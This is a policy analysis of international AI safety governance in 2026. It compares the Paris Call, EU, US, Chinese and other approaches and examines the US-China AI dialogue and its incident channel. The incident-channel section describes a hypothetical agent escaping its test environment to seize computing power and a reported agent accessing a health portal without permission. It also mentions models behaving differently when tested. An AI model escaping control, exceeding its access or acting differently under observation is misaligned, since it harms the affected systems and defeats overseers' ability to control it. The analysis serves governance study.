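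The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, lists six signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. These three most likely joined after Canada published its list, since the Call remains open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page.

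Only three of the EU's 27 governments appear on either list. The US government is on neither, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. The text gives good grounds for this complaint. It sets no deadline and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. One paragraph commits signatories to independent evaluation, but another asks developers to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, governments and companies will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

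The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but Canada's version does not. Canada may simply have published an earlier draft.

China could accept more of the Call than China's absence from it suggests. Its safety standards are those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so Beijing would keep control of its own. Independent evaluation, published test results and protection for whistleblowers would be harder to accept. A Chinese engineer who reported that a leading model was dangerous would need protection from the company and probably from the state.

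### The approaches compared

The table compares the approaches on five questions. The American row describes the Trump administration's policy, and the Manchester Compact row describes a proposal.

| | Who may join? | What is the purpose? | What does "safe" cover? | What is binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Partners that Washington chooses | Spread American AI and keep the lead | Mainly national security, including cyberattacks and weapons | Export controls, but no international AI rules | A government institute, largely by agreement with companies |
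| **EU AI Act** | EU members; foreign companies must comply in the EU | One market, with protection for people | Health, safety, basic rights and systemic risks | The Act, in stages | Companies, national authorities and the Commission |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Members and negotiating countries; others by unanimous invitation | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Harm to rights more than accidents | The treaty, for countries that ratify it | National oversight bodies and meetings of the parties |
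| **G7 Hiroshima process** | Supporters may join the Friends Group | Guide developers | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying, harm to rights | Nothing | Companies report on themselves |
| **Manchester Compact** | G20 members | Keep AI under human control | Loss of control and misuse | Nothing so far | Independent experts |
| **Paris Call** | Governments and companies that endorse it | Common tests and faster warnings | Misuse, loss of control, removal of safeguards | Nothing | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
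| **China** | All states, through the UN and WAICO | Equal access and an equal say, with a minimum of safety | Accidents, loss of control, political content and secure supply | Rules for public services at home; the WAICO agreement abroad | Companies and regulators at home, nobody abroad |

On binding rules, the clearest divide is between Europe and the other three. China, the United States and Britain all prefer to keep their international commitments on civilian AI voluntary, at least for now. China and Britain both want people to stay in charge of AI, but of the two, only Britain proposes independent scrutiny, as the last column shows. That difference is sharper than any in their statements about human control.

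China has the broadest definition of "safe", but a broad definition doesn't make people safer if regulators spend most of their effort on one part of it. The American definition is narrower, and officials working from it have published detailed tests of what models can do in a cyberattack.

### "China wants rules, the United States does not"

This contrast describes the speeches of 2025 and 2026 fairly well. China supports the UN's Panel and Dialogue, and the United States rejects both.

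That description doesn't fit the United States and China over a longer period. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. China still doesn't appear to have a binding rule of this kind about dangerous capabilities. Donald Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The United States also led the first General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's treaty, but never ratified the treaty.

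The Trump administration supports some binding rules, including American controls on advanced chips, which affect companies in many countries. Kratsios objects to rules that international bodies would make for American companies, but his objection does not cover rules that the American government makes for others.

China's support for AI governance through the UN also has limits. It has mostly backed non-binding texts, and it abstained when the General Assembly asked for progress towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. China wants a universal process but has been vague about the obligations that should result, while the current US government rejects the process itself.

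### "The West stresses safety, China development"

Britain's Miliband told the Security Council in September 2026 that people could get AI's great benefits only once regulation was in place, according to 尚 and 谭. That comes closer to making safety a condition of AI development than most Chinese statements do. China's Fu Cong called for equal emphasis on development and security, and Kratsios of the United States argued against slowing down. China's public position that day was between those of Britain and the United States.

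Western governments also change their emphasis. France gave much of its attention to investment and access when it hosted the 2025 summit, but 19 months later Barrot wanted AI's capabilities to grow no faster than people's understanding of the risks. The EU postponed its high-risk rules to help companies, much as Chinese regulators softened their chatbot rules in 2023. The Paris Call begins by describing AI as a source of "economic, scientific, and social progress", so its signatories are also trying to balance development and safety.

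The contrast between Western caution and China's approach is better supported when it concerns published testing. Britain and the United States have institutes that test advanced models, including Chinese ones, for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. Chinese institutes run similar tests, but outsiders see less of them. Britain and the United States are therefore the two most useful examples of Western caution on testing, although Britain wants global standards and the United States opposes them.

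The United States, the EU, Britain and France differ too much on AI safety to be summarized as "the West". Britain and France now use stricter language about safety than China does. American policy is worded less strictly but includes serious testing. The EU has put some safety requirements into law, but has since delayed part of that law.

### The case against UN-led governance

The American government makes this case most forcefully. It has three parts that don't depend on disliking China or the UN.

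One objection to concentrating power in a single global rule-making body is that its mistakes would apply everywhere. If Europe regulated medical AI too strictly and America too loosely, people could compare the results and each side could correct itself. Under a single world rule, they would have no such comparison. Kratsios also fears that someone could use central control for tyranny.

The argument is good for medical AI but much weaker for an engineered epidemic, because an epidemic that began in a country with careless rules would also harm people elsewhere. It also works best as an objection to a world regulator, which China hasn't proposed. A main channel that connects different sets of rules would still allow countries to compare them.

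A second concern is that many UN members censor their citizens, and a global rule that AI must be "safe" could make censorship look respectable. This worry is realistic because *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also covers political security. Human rights groups raised a similar objection to the UN's cybercrime convention, fearing that governments would use it to justify surveillance. UN negotiators could reduce the problem by limiting an agreement to specific dangers, such as biological weapons, and stating that it doesn't cover political speech. It is unclear whether China would accept that exclusion.

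Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires questions and correct answers that are themselves dangerous. A leak becomes much more likely if all 193 UN member governments can read them. A few institutes that trust each other can share the details among themselves and publish only the conclusions.

This strongly supports restricting access to the tests, but it does little to justify excluding most countries from decisions about what the tests should cover or what should happen when a model fails. Inspectors from international bodies already handle confidential information about nuclear and chemical facilities without sharing it with every government.

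Together, these arguments justify limits on what the UN should do, but they don't explain why the United States opposed the Scientific Panel, which has no power over anyone.

### The case against closed groups

ABC News reports that Fu warned the Council in September 2026 against countries "banding together" into an us-against-them clique, and against major powers that seek "digital hegemony". According to the United Nations, Russia's representative had made the complaint more specifically a year earlier, criticising the Bletchley and Paris summits by name and asking who would decide what counts as responsible use of AI.

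Some of this is rhetoric, but it also contains a serious argument. The members of a closed group write the tests, and they know their own companies' models best. If they agree on a safety certificate and hospitals elsewhere start to require it, a Chinese or Indian developer with a safe model might still fail because the test assumes American documents or English instructions. The group would then have created a trade barrier, perhaps without meaning to.

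Closed groups may also choose members for the wrong reason, giving more weight to a laboratory's nationality than to how careful it is, as with American chip controls. Shared values are a sensible entry requirement for a human rights treaty, because a government's political system affects whether it will keep its promises, but less so for an agreement on shutting down a model that resists its operators.

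The chip controls also damage trust. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a Western safety standard is meant to prevent accidents or to slow down Chinese companies. American officials have the same suspicion when China talks about safety.

The case against some of the groups is weaker than the case against others. Russia's complaint about the summits does not fit China well, because China attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, and also signed the Paris statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Paris Call is open to any government. Sierra Leone told the Council in 2025 that the UN should lead in shaping a fair system of AI governance and signed the Paris Call the following year, so its government evidently thought it could support both.

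Still, a country that endorses a finished text has less influence than one that helped to write it. China's criticism is fair on this point, and it applies equally to countries that join WAICO late.

Some information should stay within a small group even if everyone gets a say in the rules. A government that learned exactly how a rival's models could break into a power grid might use that knowledge, so Britain and China would each have reason to worry about giving the other such details.

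### Strict rules for a few or weak rules for all

Most of the dispute is about whether a rule should be stricter or cover more developers. In an invented example, twelve companies (six American, four Chinese and two European) can build dangerous models. Without a rule, each has a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident. A weak rule lowers this to 1.5%, a medium rule to 1% and a strict rule to 0.5%.

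| Rule | Serious accidents expected in 100 years |
|---|---|
| No rule | 24 |
| Strict rule for European companies only | 21 |
| Weak rule for all twelve | 18 |
| Strict rule for American and European companies | 12 |
| Medium rule for all twelve | 12 |
| Strict rule for all twelve | 6 |

If China's companies carry on as before, a strict Western agreement does better here than a weak universal one, which supports the American and European preference for smaller groups. But if China's government sees the agreement's members as a hostile bloc and tells its companies to hurry, and the companies' risk doubles to 4%, the total rises from 12 to 20 and the weak universal rule does slightly better.

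The second row shows the disadvantage of leaving out both leading powers. The Paris Call has a similar disadvantage, although the American companies that signed it could keep their promises without their government.

Britain's plan for the G20 aims to apply the medium rule to everyone, since almost all the companies that matter are in member countries. In this example, that would work as well as a strict Western agreement, with less risk of provoking a race. Burnham's office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards specify what independent experts may see and what happens when a model fails, the United States and China will have definite terms to accept or refuse.

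## Direct talks between China and the United States

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both arrangements are outside the UN, so they test how strongly China prefers to work through the UN when it can deal with Washington directly.

### One meeting in Geneva

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a feature from the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻). The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side, led by a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America, objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the UN should be the main channel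 for global AI governance.

No second round followed, and neither government seems to have explained why. One likely reason is that China wanted to discuss technology controls, which American officials had refused to negotiate. Another is that Biden left office eight months after the first round. The two presidents still agreed on a narrower point in November 2024, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

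Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI again.

### AI at the trade talks

The new talks began among economic officials. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They also had to deal with critical minerals and a trade truce due to expire on 10 November, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

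Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The qualification is necessary because the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

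Giving the job to He had an advantage, because a vice-premier has power that China's AI experts often lack. But it also means that AI safety now shares an agenda with tariffs and rare-earth magnets, so a dispute over magnets could interrupt talks about AI systems that escape human control.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, he told Trump at the White House that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He wanted them to continue the AI dialogue, prevent misuse together and keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Trump says that AI affects humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

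Each government then published its own version of the results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
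| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two versions are almost identical in substance, and neither mentions the UN, common rules or limits on development. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry continued to call the technology AI. Asked about the change on 26 September, the ministry said only that it takes the American position seriously and "respects" the American wording,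 according to a Chinese report of the answer.

Trump objects to the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. CCTV reports that on 29 September he ordered the American government to stop using it. The new name could cause confusion because researchers use "superintelligence" in a narrower sense. If an ordinary agent broke into a power company, that would be an "SI incident" in Trump's sense but not in theirs. The Chinese wording avoids this confusion.

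### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These expectations were more ambitious than anything in the September texts.

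Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

Two American accounts of the results followed on 20 November:

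- **Safety rules.** Trump told reporters that he had agreed with Xi to draw up AI safety rules jointly, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. This doesn't have to contradict what he said in Shenzhen, since a president can reject rules for 193 countries and accept rules for two.
- **Military AI.** Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

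In one interview, Bessent first applied the military agreement to "any" military decision and then to "major" actions. An army that attacked one truck with an autonomous drone would break the first version but probably not the second. China's UN ambassador had also called in September for humans to make the final decision, which is a stronger requirement than being "involved".

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. The reports from Shenzhen name the two leaders and Bessent, who made the trip, but neither government appears to have published a list of delegates, an agenda or a joint text. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised dialogue, or held a separate session without announcing it. The reports don't mention any exchange of testing methods.

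The two countries continued to compete over AI before and after the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Afterwards, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the leaders left unresolved.

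### How an incident channel would have to work

The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement. CCTV reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI compared the idea to the "red phone" of the Cold War. The red phone was an encrypted telegraph line between Washington and Moscow that opened in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two governments communicated.

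An AI channel would be harder to run, because the governments don't operate most of the systems that could cause an incident. Suppose that a company in Hangzhou is testing an agent. At three in the afternoon the agent breaks out of its test environment and enters the computers of a port in California, looking for more computing power. It is two in the morning in Washington, and all that the port's engineers can see is an attack from China. A useful warning would take six steps:

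1. **The company tells its government.** If its managers hide the escape or don't notice it, Chinese officials have nothing to report. This can easily go wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal without permission, and the company apologised publicly only on 28 September, according to CCTV.
2. **Officials decide whether it counts.** The agent hasn't damaged anything yet. A rule that covers only proven harm would keep them silent, while a rule that covers every escape might produce so many warnings that nobody reads them.
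3. **Somebody calls somebody.** The Chinese official needs the name of an American who is awake, understands the problem and can reach the port. A trade negotiator is probably the wrong person.
4. **The call comes in time.** If the agent enters a new network every 20 minutes, a warning after one hour finds it in three networks, and a warning after twelve hours finds it in 36.
5. **The caller discloses enough.** The Americans need to know how the agent gets in and how to stop it. But a description of the weakness it exploits would also help an attacker, and it might reveal how capable the Chinese model is.
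6. **The Americans decide whether to believe it.** A government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Access to the agent's logs would help, as would a record of honest warnings about smaller incidents.

The two governments have publicly settled very little of this:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Is there a direct channel? | Both sides agreed to one |
| What counts as an incident? | "Serious" incidents, with no published definition |
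| Who calls whom? | Nothing |
| How fast? | "Promptly", with no deadline |
| What must the caller disclose? | Nothing |
| What happens after a warning? | Nothing |

The word "serious" and the promise of speed come from Bessent, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel. Officials may have settled some of these points in private, and a few, such as the telephone numbers, should stay private.

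It is uncertain whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in a CCTV report of 5 October that he understood it was already running. Five weeks later, Bessent still spoke of setting it up.

Bessent also described the channel as a way to ensure that each side can warn the other, which does not oblige either side to do so. In the Hangzhou case, Chinese officials could say nothing without breaking any published promise if they decided that the embarrassment was worse than the risk.

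Military mistakes are another gap. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer discovered the error just in time. The case might not count as an AI incident because no AI system had escaped or attacked anything, but a similar mistake about a Chinese ship could start a fight.

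Specialists who discussed the talks in Washington in October recommended starting small. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, beginning with what is already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This would let officials practise before an emergency, though public information wouldn't have helped the port. Sheehan wanted technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when tested. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early for arms control because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

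### Whether China has moved away from the UN

According to Sputnik's Chinese report, a foreign journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun on 28 September whether China was changing its position and whether a bilateral mechanism could serve as a framework for the whole world. The journalist said that China had always wanted a broad, multilateral approach with ethical standards and human control, while Washington preferred a limited one based on safety and warnings, and that the new channel looked more like the American idea.

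Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel. He also called the talks with Washington "an important pathway for advancing the development of AI for good globally" and part of a stable relationship between the two countries, Global Times reports. He implied that China's position hadn't changed, but didn't say whether the bilateral mechanism was enough or how its results would reach the UN.

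Guo's answer is consistent, though limited. A main channel leaves room for others, and a warning about a runaway agent has to go directly to the people who can stop the agent, without waiting for 193 governments to debate it. An AI hotline wouldn't replace the UN, just as the 1963 hotline didn't.

Trump says he and Xi agreed to write joint safety rules. Talks between two powers can lead to rules for other countries too. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other governments obtained changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the revised treaty in 1968. Without the two powers' agreement there would probably have been no treaty worth joining. But the treaty also recognised five countries as nuclear powers and barred all its other members from having nuclear weapons, which shows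 how countries that write the first draft can protect their own position.

Some Chinese commentators expect AI talks to lead to wider rules. A commentary from China Economic Net, a state news site, argues that the two countries can use the dialogue to help build global rules. Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that the talks would give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership. His description of power is realistic, but it fits badly with the sovereign equality and "true multilateralism" that Chinese diplomats defend at the UN, because it gives the other 191 members no leading role.

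The American government has said it doesn't want the talks to grow into anything larger. Kratsios wrote after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China may sincerely hope to take the results to the UN, but the United States opposes the idea.

China could still act alone by proposing its own definition of a serious AI incident at the UN, or by promising to give every affected country the warning it gives the United States. If the agent from Hangzhou also entered a hospital network in Kenya, the published September texts would not require China or the United States to tell the Kenyan government.
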